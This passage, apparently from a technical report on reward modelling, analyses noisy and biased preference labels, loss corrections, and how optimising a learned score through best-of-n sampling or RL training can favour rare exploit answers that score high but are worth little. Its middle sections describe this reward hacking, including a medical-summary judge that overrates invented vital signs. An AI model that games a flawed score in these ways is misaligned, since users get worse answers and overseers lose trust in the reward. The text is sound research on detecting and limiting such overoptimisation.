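The model assumes that the gaps between scores add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 84% of the time. A group's preferences may not fit this assumption. Suppose a third of the people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

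### When one answer always wins

If a beats b in every recorded comparison, the loss for that pair is ℓ(z) alone. It falls from 0.127 at z = 2 to 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10 but never reaches a minimum, so training keeps widening the gap. This is common because a pair with only one label always has a one-sided record.

An aggregator uses the same weights for every pair, so pairs that favor different weights can keep the weights finite. But if some set of weights puts the recorded winner ahead in every pair, the data are called separable, and the weights can grow without limit, as the scores and cut-offs can in the ordinal model. With ten judges, any ten comparisons are separable if their lists of score differences are linearly independent, and a neural network can separate far more comparisons.

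Developers deal with this by stopping training early or penalising large scores, and the size of the gap then depends on that choice. If a always beats b and the penalty is 0.05z², the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.63. With a penalty of 0.005z² and the same labels, it is lowest at 3.36. A squared loss, (z − 1)², avoids the problem because it is lowest when the gap is 1. Bareilles and colleagues point out that it also pulls down gaps that would otherwise be larger than 1.

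### Labels flipped at random

People misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button. In the simplest model of these mistakes, every label has the same probability e of naming the wrong winner. If a share p of people truly prefer a, then a wins a share

p̃ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

of the recorded comparisons. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, that is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The fitted gap is log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, when it should be log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20.

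The order of the scores can be recovered as long as e is below a half. Subtracting a half from both sides of the formula gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so the answer most people prefer still wins most comparisons. However, the gaps between scores do not all shrink in the same proportion. The table shows the effect of flipping 20% of labels.

| True share preferring a | True gap | Recorded share | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as share of true gap |
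|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |

No fitted gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the largest gaps lose the most.

This matters for an aggregator because its weights determine how it trades one judge's score against another's. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ only in truthfulness, by one point, and people prefer the more truthful answer 99% of the time. The other half differ only in clarity, by one point, and people prefer the clearer answer 90% of the time. The correct weights are 4.60 for truthfulness and 2.20 for clarity. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the fitted weights are 1.35 and 1.05. An answer that is one point less truthful than its rival but 1.5 points clearer should score 1.30 lower, but with the fitted weights it scores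 0.22 higher. The aggregator still orders both kinds of training pair correctly, but it overvalues clarity relative to truthfulness.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to detect shrunken gaps between scores, because it depends only on which of the two scores is higher. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of their graded training labels with random ones, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell only from 0.843 to 0.757.

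### Flips that depend on the answer

Some mistakes favour a particular kind of answer. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short, correct answer to a long, padded one if they read both carefully, but a quarter of that 60% pick the long one because it looks thorough. The other 40% make no mistakes. The short answer then wins only 45% of comparisons, so it ranks below the long one, and collecting more labels makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

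In general, let e₁ be the flip rate among people who truly prefer a and e₂ the rate among people who truly prefer b. The recorded share is

p̃ = (1 − e₁)p + e₂(1 − p).

If e₂ is zero, the order reverses once e₁ exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 17% when p is 0.6 and 44% when p is 0.9, so as this kind of bias grows, it reverses close comparisons first.

A bias toward whichever answer appears first is much easier to deal with. Suppose raters never err when the better answer comes first and err 40% of the time when it comes second. If the developer shows each answer first half the time, the result is the same as a uniform flip rate of 20%. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalence of this kind. It gives the example of an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over answers from GPT-3 regardless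 of quality. Swapping positions does not fix that bias, because the annotator favours GPT-4's answer in either position. If 40% of people truly prefer GPT-4's answer and half of the others choose it anyway, it wins 70% of comparisons wherever it appears.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If flips are uniform and the developer knows e, a modified loss can undo them. We want a loss ℓ̃ whose average over random flips equals the original loss on the correct label. Suppose the aggregator puts the true winner ahead by z. The label is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so we need

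(1 − e)ℓ̃(z) + eℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same must hold when the aggregator puts the true winner behind by z:

(1 − e)ℓ̃(−z) + eℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z).

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − e and the lower one by e, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(−z). Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − e)ℓ(z) − eℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e).

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed this loss for training on preferences. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a more general version for yes-or-no labels, with a separate flip rate for each class.

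For the logistic loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, and the formula simplifies to

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − [e/(1 − 2e)] z.

The correction therefore adds a constant push towards the recorded winner. With e = 0.2 the push is one third, which raises the fitted gap for a 74% win rate from 1.05 back to 2.20.

The correction increases the size of every label's gradient by the same amount, whether the label is right or wrong. This works on average because right labels are more common, but when the flip rate e is near 0.5, they are only slightly more common. Under the ordinary logistic loss, the gradient from one label never exceeds 1 in size. The correction adds 2 to that when e is 0.4 and 24.5 when e is 0.49, so the fit depends on a small difference between large opposing gradients. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with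 noise-free labels, that is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 2,500 times at 0.49.

The corrected loss also makes one-sided records more dangerous. With e = 0.2, if more than 80% of a pair's comparisons agree, the loss for that pair falls below zero and keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. With only a few labels per pair, such agreement will often happen by chance.

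An error in e can also greatly distort the estimated gap. If the true rate is 0.2, the gap should be 2.20, but assuming a rate of 0.1 gives 1.39 and assuming 0.25 gives 3.89. The win rate alone cannot determine e, since 74% could mean that 90% of people prefer a and a fifth of the labels are wrong, or that 74% prefer a and every label is right. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning e by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data.

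Label smoothing, a popular alternative, minimises (1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z). It keeps the estimated gap finite when all the labels for a pair agree. But label noise already shrinks the gap, and smoothing shrinks it again by treating the labels as even less certain. In the running example, the gap falls to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on film reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model. A sentiment classifier supplied the true scores, and they flipped each comparison's label with probability 0.4. They trained a reward model with each loss, then trained GPT-2 to maximise the reward model's score. The average true score was 0.94 with the corrected loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. With clean labels it was 0.99.

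### Symmetric losses

Another approach is to pick a loss whose minimum stays in the same place under uniform flips, which avoids having to know the flip rate e. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K for every z. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), is symmetric with K = 1. For example, it is 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.88 at z = −2.

If the aggregator puts the true winner ahead by z, the average of a symmetric loss over random flips is

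(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − e)ℓ(z) + e[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK.

This is the loss on the correct label, multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The average over all pairs has the same form, so the weights that minimise the loss on clean labels also minimise it on noisy ones. This holds for any form of aggregator. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same result for labels with more than two categories, if a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other categories. Star ratings probably don't meet that condition, because a rating is more likely to be off by one star than by four.

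However, a symmetric loss does not recover the size of the gap. If a share p of people prefer a, the average loss is (2p − 1)ℓ(z) + (1 − p)K. With the sigmoid loss, this average is lowest when z is as large as possible, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. In the truthfulness and clarity example, the sigmoid loss would raise both weights without limit and leave the trade-off between them undetermined. To learn the trade-off, the developer would need pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other is clearer.

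Symmetric losses are also harder to minimise. A convex loss has no false minima when the aggregator is linear, but Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) explain in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that the only convex symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − z, which has no lower bound.

Many uses of a preference score need only the order of the items. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that a developer can optimise the AUC from noisy yes-or-no labels on single items, such as a thumbs up or down, without estimating the noise rates. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores above a randomly chosen bad one.

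Nishimori and colleagues apply symmetric losses to preferences. They assume that most people prefer whichever answer has the higher true score, that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data, that the chance of a label being flipped does not depend on the answers, and that the data are unlimited. Under these assumptions, minimising a symmetric loss ranks all the answers correctly. They also prove that if a developer trains a language model to maximise a correctly ordered score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, its average true score will be higher than the original model's, though not necessarily as high as possible.

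An experiment to test the idea used 10,000 training pairs of handwritten digit images. The digit in each image was its true score, and the Bradley-Terry model generated the labels. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher. The ramp loss is a piecewise-linear version of the sigmoid loss.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
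| Logistic | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the logistic loss should also get the order right, so the 12-point difference between logistic and sigmoid at 20% flips probably comes from memorising wrong labels. The network saw each pair about a hundred times. When a label strongly contradicts the network's scores, the size of the gradient is close to 1 under the logistic loss but close to zero under the sigmoid loss. A linear aggregator with 11 parameters can't memorise 10,000 labels, so it should gain much less from switching to the sigmoid loss.

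Nishimori and colleagues also trained a small Llama language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini judge its answers against reference answers. With 40% of labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, the model won 60.7% of the time when trained with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss also led without added flips, by 63.3% to 60.3%, so robustness to those flips explains only part of its lead. The corrected loss did worse than in the film-review test. At the 40% flip rate it won 55.2% of the time, no better than the logistic loss, even though the researchers gave it the true rate.

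### How much accuracy survives

Most of these guarantees concern the minimum of the loss, but developers often stop training long before reaching it. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps. They represent each example as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. The points form two clusters, and the correct preference in one cluster is the opposite of the correct preference in the other. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters are far enough apart and the flip rate satisfies

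e ≤ ½ − O( [(2 + γ)/γ] √(log N / N) ),

where N is the number of examples, then with high probability the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

c · exp( −dγ² / [5(2 + γ)] )

for some constant c. The bound on the flip rate approaches one half as N grows, so with enough well-separated data even a very noisy dataset gives nearly perfect predictions. When the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/[γ²(1 − 2e)²], ignoring logarithms, which is the same dependence on e that Chowdhury and colleagues found. The result covers the logistic, squared and hinge losses.

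The guarantee depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With γ = 1, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ for 512 dimensions but 0.51 for ten. The theorem also requires at least 64 dimensions, so it applies to large language models, whose internal representations have thousands, but not to an aggregator that takes ten judge scores as input.

Im and Li checked the pattern by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about personality traits. For a trait where the two groups' average representations were 5.1 units apart, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as they flipped more labels. For a trait where the distance was 18.3, accuracy held up until the flip rate was much higher. They recommend measuring this distance before training and using a noise-aware method if it is small. They also expect their theorem to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with e as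 the average. That can't be true if the high rates are concentrated on one kind of answer, as they were in the example of the long, padded answer.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, a method meant to find wrong labels by looking at similar answers. It uses yes-or-no labels on single answers instead of comparisons. An existing reward model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and a small network predicts the label from the list.

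The training step matches labels to predictions using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for matching one answer's label to another answer's prediction is the squared distance between the two answers' lists plus the loss between the label and the prediction. A "bad" label therefore has a high penalty if the network predicts "good" for all similar answers. The method matches only a fraction κ of the data, set to one minus the estimated noise rate, which leaves out the labels with the highest penalties. The network then trains on the rest, and the process repeats.

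With 20% of training labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised R² on clean test labels from 0.087 to 0.308 on the HelpSteer dataset, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The best competing method scored 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752. Pan and colleagues designed the method for noise that varies from answer to answer but flipped labels at fixed rates in these tests, so these results don't establish whether it handles such noise. They also prove a bound on the true error, but only for the labels the method keeps.

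Comparing neighbours cannot reveal a bias they share. If raters overrate long answers, the answers most similar to a long one are probably long too, and their labels have the same error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when noise looks like a real pattern.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, did test flips that depend on the answer. Noisy labels alone generally cannot identify such flip rates, so the method keeps clean labels for 5% of the training data. A second network estimates two rates for each answer: the chance that it gets a bad label if it is good, and the chance that it gets a good label if it is bad. The network adjusts these rates until the corrected labels match the clean labels on similar answers. The corrected loss then uses them in place of a single e.

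To simulate the noise, the researchers made each label's flip rate depend on the score that a separate model, trained on clean data, gave to the answer. These are the results on HelpSteer:

| Method | R² on clean test labels |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 |
| Corrected loss with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 |
| SelectiveRM, without clean labels | 0.286 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 |

A negative R² means the predictions were worse than giving every answer the average label. The second row shows how little a uniform correction helps when the noise isn't uniform. On the other two datasets the damage was smaller, and CleanRM raised R² from 0.383 to 0.483 and from 0.652 to 0.803. A model generated the pattern of flips, which probably made them easier for another network to learn than human mistakes would be.

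### From score error to misordered pairs

A developer who trains on ratings usually reports squared error, and one who trains on comparisons reports the share of pairs in the right order. A small squared error does limit the number of misordered pairs. Let δ(a) = f(a) − u(a) be the aggregator's error on answer a. It can put two answers in the wrong order only if their errors differ by at least the true gap between them. Suppose the two answers to each prompt are independent draws from the same source, and let M be the average squared error. The average of [δ(a) − δ(b)]² is then at most 2M. A squared difference that averages 2M can be as large as Δ² in at most a share 2M/Δ² of cases, so

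share of pairs misordered despite a true gap of at least Δ ≤ 2M/Δ².

If M is 0.25, meaning a typical error of half a point, at most 5.6% of pairs have a gap of three points or more and are still in the wrong order. The bound rises to 12.5% for gaps of two points or more, and to 50% for gaps of one point or more, which is too loose to be useful. These bounds can double if errors on paired answers tend to have opposite signs.

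*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar limit for preference probabilities. The slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so the average error in the predicted probability is at most ¼√(2M), or 0.18 when M is 0.25. In both bounds, M measures error against the true score, so a small error against biased labels guarantees only that the aggregator roughly reproduces the biased order.

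The converse fails, because an aggregator can correctly order every pair of answers to the same prompt and still have a large squared error. Suppose two answers to one prompt are worth 7 and 8, and two answers to another are worth 2 and 3. An aggregator that scores the first pair 1 and 2 and the second pair 5 and 6 gets both comparisons right, but its average squared error is 22.5 and it rates both poor answers above both good ones. Comparisons within a prompt can't detect this error, because they don't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. A developer could safely use these scores to choose between answers to the same prompt. But a cascade that calls a stronger model whenever the score is below 4 would replace the two good answers and keep the two poor ones.

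## Theory: why a small prediction error does not make a score safe to optimise

Every measure of error so far is an average over answers like those in the training data. A developer who optimises a score looks for the answers that score highest. These may be very rare, so a small average error does not show that the score is accurate for them.

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

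### How much selection inflates the winning score

Suppose that for one prompt the score is f = u + δ, where the true value u and the error δ are independent and normally distributed, and δ averages zero. Let κₙ be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16. The winning score is then above the mean by an average of

κₙ √[Var(u) + Var(δ)].

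Only part of this lead is real. On average, the true value of an answer is above the mean by only a fraction ρ = Var(u)/[Var(u) + Var(δ)] of its score's lead. The rest is luck, so the score overstates the winner's value by

κₙ Var(δ) / √[Var(u) + Var(δ)].

If true scores have a mean of 6, and true scores and prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the answer with the highest predicted score out of 16 has an average predicted score of 8.5 but an average true score of only 7.25.

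*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when we choose the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the formula for this overestimate when language models rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test.

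An inflated score is not necessarily harmful. In this example, the winner is still 1.25 points better than a typical answer, and increasing n always improves the winner.

### An exact predictor has already corrected for this

With squared error, the ideal aggregator is h(J), the average true value of all answers with judge scores J. If training finds h exactly, the answers it scores at 7.25 are worth 7.25 on average. In the example, h would move the winner's 8.5 halfway back to the mean, to the correct 7.25. Noisy judges cause the same shrinkage in fitted slopes, and here it is useful. It doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same answer wins.

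In theory, this also protects a model trained on the score. Developers usually train a model to maximise its average score minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far its answer probabilities have moved from the original ones. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(f/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Answers with the same judge scores get the same multiplier, so training doesn't change their relative proportions, and their average value is still h. So a model trained on an exact predictor would be as good as its scores indicate, even with a very small λ.

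If this argument is right, the danger must come from estimation error, biased labels or answers unlike the training data. But the argument requires h to be exact for each prompt separately. An aggregator is usually fitted to many prompts at once, so it can be perfectly calibrated over the whole dataset and still overrate the highest-scoring answer on a typical prompt. Suppose true values have a variance of 3 between prompts and 1 within each prompt, and a single judge adds noise with a variance of 1. Over the whole dataset, true values account for 4/5 of the variance in the judge's scores, so h shrinks every difference between scores to 4/5 of its size. Within a prompt, they account for only half of the variance. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then gets a score from h that is 2.0 points above its prompt's average, but its true value is only 1.25 points above average.

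An aggregator fitted to few labels also differs from h by chance, and selection favours answers that it scores too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that optimisation did more damage when the reward model had less training data or noisier labels. Shrinking the scores further can help, but Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that such corrections are sensitive to assumptions about how the true values are distributed, especially after selection.

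Biased labels remove the protection altogether. If the error δ in the first example is a bias that the human raters share, the labels equal u + δ. The aggregator then predicts the labels perfectly, so fitting it to them does not shrink its scores. The winner's score and label are both 8.5, but its true value is 7.25.

### One answer in a thousand

Rare answers can do much more damage. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the aggregator, so that it scores 9 but is worth only 1. The score is exactly right for all other answers, which are worth between 4 and 8, with every value in that range equally likely. The exploits add

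0.001 × (9 − 1)² = 0.064

to the average squared error, and the score's R² against the true values is 0.95. The table shows what happens under best-of-n sampling.

| Answers sampled (n) | Chance of at least one exploit | Average score of the winner | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

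The true value peaks at about n = 23 and then falls, while the score keeps rising. A developer who tested only up to n = 16 would miss the decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

If the exploits had distinctive judge scores, an exact predictor would not make this mistake, since h would give them a 1. But the aggregator has to learn that from labels, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers has a 37% chance of containing no exploits.

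The share of exploits can rise more suddenly with training than with sampling. Suppose, for simplicity, that every ordinary answer scores 7. Training with a penalty weight λ then multiplies the odds of an exploit by e^(2/λ). Exploits make up 0.7% of the trained model's answers when λ is 1, 29% when it is 1/3 and 96% when it is 1/5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, in general, the effect of errors in the score grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker.

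### When accuracy is enough

A small average error is enough if the optimised model's answers are well represented among the answers used to measure that error. Let π₀(a) be the original model's probability of writing answer a, and π(a) the optimised model's. Define the coverage coefficient C as the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over the optimised model's answers. It is 1 if nothing has changed, and it is large if the model now writes answers that used to be rare. If M is the average squared error on the original model's answers, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

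average size of the error on the optimised model's answers ≤ √(C × M).

A model that writes only exploits has a C of 1,000, so the bound is √(1,000 × 0.064) = 8. This equals the error in the example, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely, so C is at most n. To guarantee an average error of at most half a point with n = 16, M must be at most 0.016. That is a typical error of an eighth of a point, measured against true values rather than labels, which is hard to achieve with an aggregator fitted to human ratings.

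Developers mostly care about regret, which is how much worse the chosen answers are than those of some better model. If the optimised model scores at least as high as the better one, its regret is at most √(C* × M) + √(C × M), where C* and C are the coverage coefficients of the better model and the optimised model. The second term is the dangerous one because optimisation can make C very large.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that low error cannot guarantee low regret without coverage. Here M is the error on the original model's answers to a single prompt. For any method of choosing an answer, and any C* from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a case with error M in which the regret is at least ¼√(C* × M). With M = 0.064 and C* = 1,000, the regret in that case is at least two points. The theorem proves that such cases exist but does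 not show that they are common.

Best-of-n sampling does worse than this limit. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows like √(n × M), apart from logarithmic factors, even though good answers are common. They propose choosing among the sampled answers with probability proportional to how far each score exceeds a cut-off, instead of always taking the top one. If the true and predicted scores are bounded, then with the right setting and enough samples, this method's regret is at most a constant times √(C* × M), and taking more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. The right setting depends on C* and M, which the developer may not know.

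### Heavy-tailed and uneven errors

A penalty on KL divergence is meant to keep a model close to answers whose scores are reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

The proof is short. Pick a high threshold t, and shift a probability of c/t onto answers that score above t. This raises the average score by about c or more, because those answers score at least t. The KL divergence is roughly

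(c/t) × log[1/P(f > t)].

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ and c = 10, the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. If the scores were normally distributed, the KL divergence would grow with t.

If the heavy tail comes from error and the true values have light tails, a model with a small KL divergence from the original can't be much better than it. Its average score can still be enormous while its true value hardly changes. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty weight would more likely increase the KL divergence as well. The two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

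A linear aggregator of judge scores from 0 to 4 has a highest possible score, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is more relevant to reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores often have no upper limit. But a bounded scale doesn't protect against rare exploits, since the scores in that example never exceed 9.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true values have no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that in best-of-n sampling with bounded true values and independent errors, the outcome depends on the shape of the error distribution. As n grows, the selected answer keeps improving if errors are normal and levels off if their tails are exponential. With heavier tails, it eventually becomes no better than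 a random answer.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose half the answers are worth 7 and have scores with a standard deviation of 1, while the other half are worth 4 and have scores with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers that score above 8, only 13% are worth 4. That share rises to 50% above 10 and 88% above 11, because the noisier scores spread further from their average. Answers that score above 11 are worth 4.4 on average, less than the 5.5 average for all answers. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, best-of-n sampling ends up choosing answers from whichever quality level has the noisiest scores.

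A squared-error fit could correct this if it had enough labels and a suitable shape. The average true value falls as the score rises above 8, which a generalised additive model can learn but a straight line can't. However, labels are scarce at the high scores where the curve matters, since only about one answer in 7,600 scores above 11.

Best-of-n sampling gets worse with larger n only if the average true value falls over some range of increasing scores. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 combinations, all on a coding task, the answers with the top eighth of scores were worse than average. The reversal therefore seems uncommon in ordinary use, but their test used 32 answers per prompt, so it cannot detect exploits as rare as one in 1,000.

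### Limiting how far the model moves

Since the bound is √(C × M), one option is to limit C directly. C minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which restricts increases in the probability of rare answers much more tightly than KL divergence does. A limit just large enough to let the model drop the worse half of its answers and double the probability of the rest would be 0.69 for KL divergence and 1 for chi-squared divergence. With these limits, exploits could make up to 16% of the model's answers under KL but only 3% under chi-squared.

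Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true value on the original model's answers, and let g be the rise in the average score after optimisation, in standard deviations. The true value then rises by at least

(1/r) × [g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

of its own standard deviations, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the scores are normal and the developer discards the lower-scoring half of the answers, so that g = 0.8 and χ² = 1. With r = 0.9, the true value is certain to rise by at least 0.4. If r is below about 0.6, the formula doesn't rule out a fall. The fitted weights in *JudgeMoE* reached only 0.383 against human labels, though noise in the labels lowers that figure.

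When Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models, using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty they used. With each penalty at its best strength, the average true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The original model scored 16.37, and a model trained with no penalty scored 9.16.

Theorists disagree about what a guarantee against overoptimisation requires. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves one for preference training with an added supervised loss, even when the data cover only some of the possible answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that such guarantees require a convexity condition that large language models don't meet, and show that the method can fail without it. They prove a guarantee for training with a chi-squared penalty, provided the data cover the answers of one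 good model well, rather than those of every model that training might produce.

### What a different loss can repair

A developer who knows roughly how the optimised model will behave can reweight the loss by multiplying each label's squared error by π(a)/π₀(a), so that training minimises the error on the answers that model is likely to give. This helps when the aggregator is too simple to fit well everywhere, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. However, n reweighted labels carry only about as much information as n/C labels collected from the optimised model. With C = 1,000, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as ten. Reweighting also can't correct the scores of exploits that are absent from the data.

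A pessimistic objective scores each answer at the low end of its plausible range instead of at the best estimate. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the prediction's standard error. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a version for linear reward models that optimises the worst-case score across all sets of weights reasonably consistent with the labels. An unusual combination of judge scores gets a larger deduction because the labels provide less information about it. According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), this approach is hard to apply to large neural networks because their confidence intervals take a lot of computation to estimate. A linear aggregator with 11 parameters doesn't have this problem, since standard regression software reports the intervals.

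Confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty due to limited data, and they are valid only if the model has the right form and the labels are unbiased. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise assumes that the model can represent the true reward, and that the data cover a good policy. If raters overrate long answers, more labels narrow the intervals around the wrong values. An exploit with ordinary judge scores also gets no extra deduction.

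Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make weaker assumptions. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the score on the original model's behaviour, and train the model to do well under the worst of them. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour the original model never produces, so the worst-case reward for that behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. The method can avoid such behaviour, but it can't determine whether any of it is good.

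Only new labels can show that, and it matters which answers get them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which several kinds of overrated answer together make up a share e of the original model's output. Finding them all by labelling that model's typical answers takes about 1/e times as many labels as the best possible sampling plan. The paper's plan starts from a model already optimised against the current score and gives extra weight to its less likely answers.

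They tested it on summaries of doctors' appointments, using a judge that overrated notes with invented vital signs. They revised the judge's rubric using eight labelled notes, with GPT-5.6 Terra standing in for a physician, and then trained a model on the revised judge. When the eight notes were typical ones, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When the eight notes came from the new sampling plan, the figure was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before training.

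Even well-chosen labels can't help if the judges give an exploit the same scores as a good answer. The developer then needs another judge that scores the two differently, as with the flaw in answer A.

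## Studies of annotators: how large and how random the errors are

The flip rates and noise variances so far have been illustrative. Researchers can't observe the latent score, so they measure how often two people disagree about the same answer and how often one person contradicts their own earlier judgment.

### How often two people agree

Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. For chatbot answers, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites agreement rates of 81% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, and 66% on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots.

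How often annotators agree depends heavily on how many close calls the sample contains. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) collected tutoring answers in six teaching styles and had a language model choose between them on behalf of students described to it. To check the model, two of the researchers judged 204 of the same comparisons without seeing its choices. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of them, and more often when the model was more confident.

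| Probability the model gave its favourite | Comparisons | Authors agreed | Agreement implied by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 38 | 55% | 52% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 63% | 68% |
| 0.9 (the maximum) | 88 | 82% | 82% |

The two authors disagreed on almost a third of the pairs, even though both were judging for the same student and their own tastes should not have mattered. The test is limited because one of them had written the student profiles and neither was a student of the kind described.

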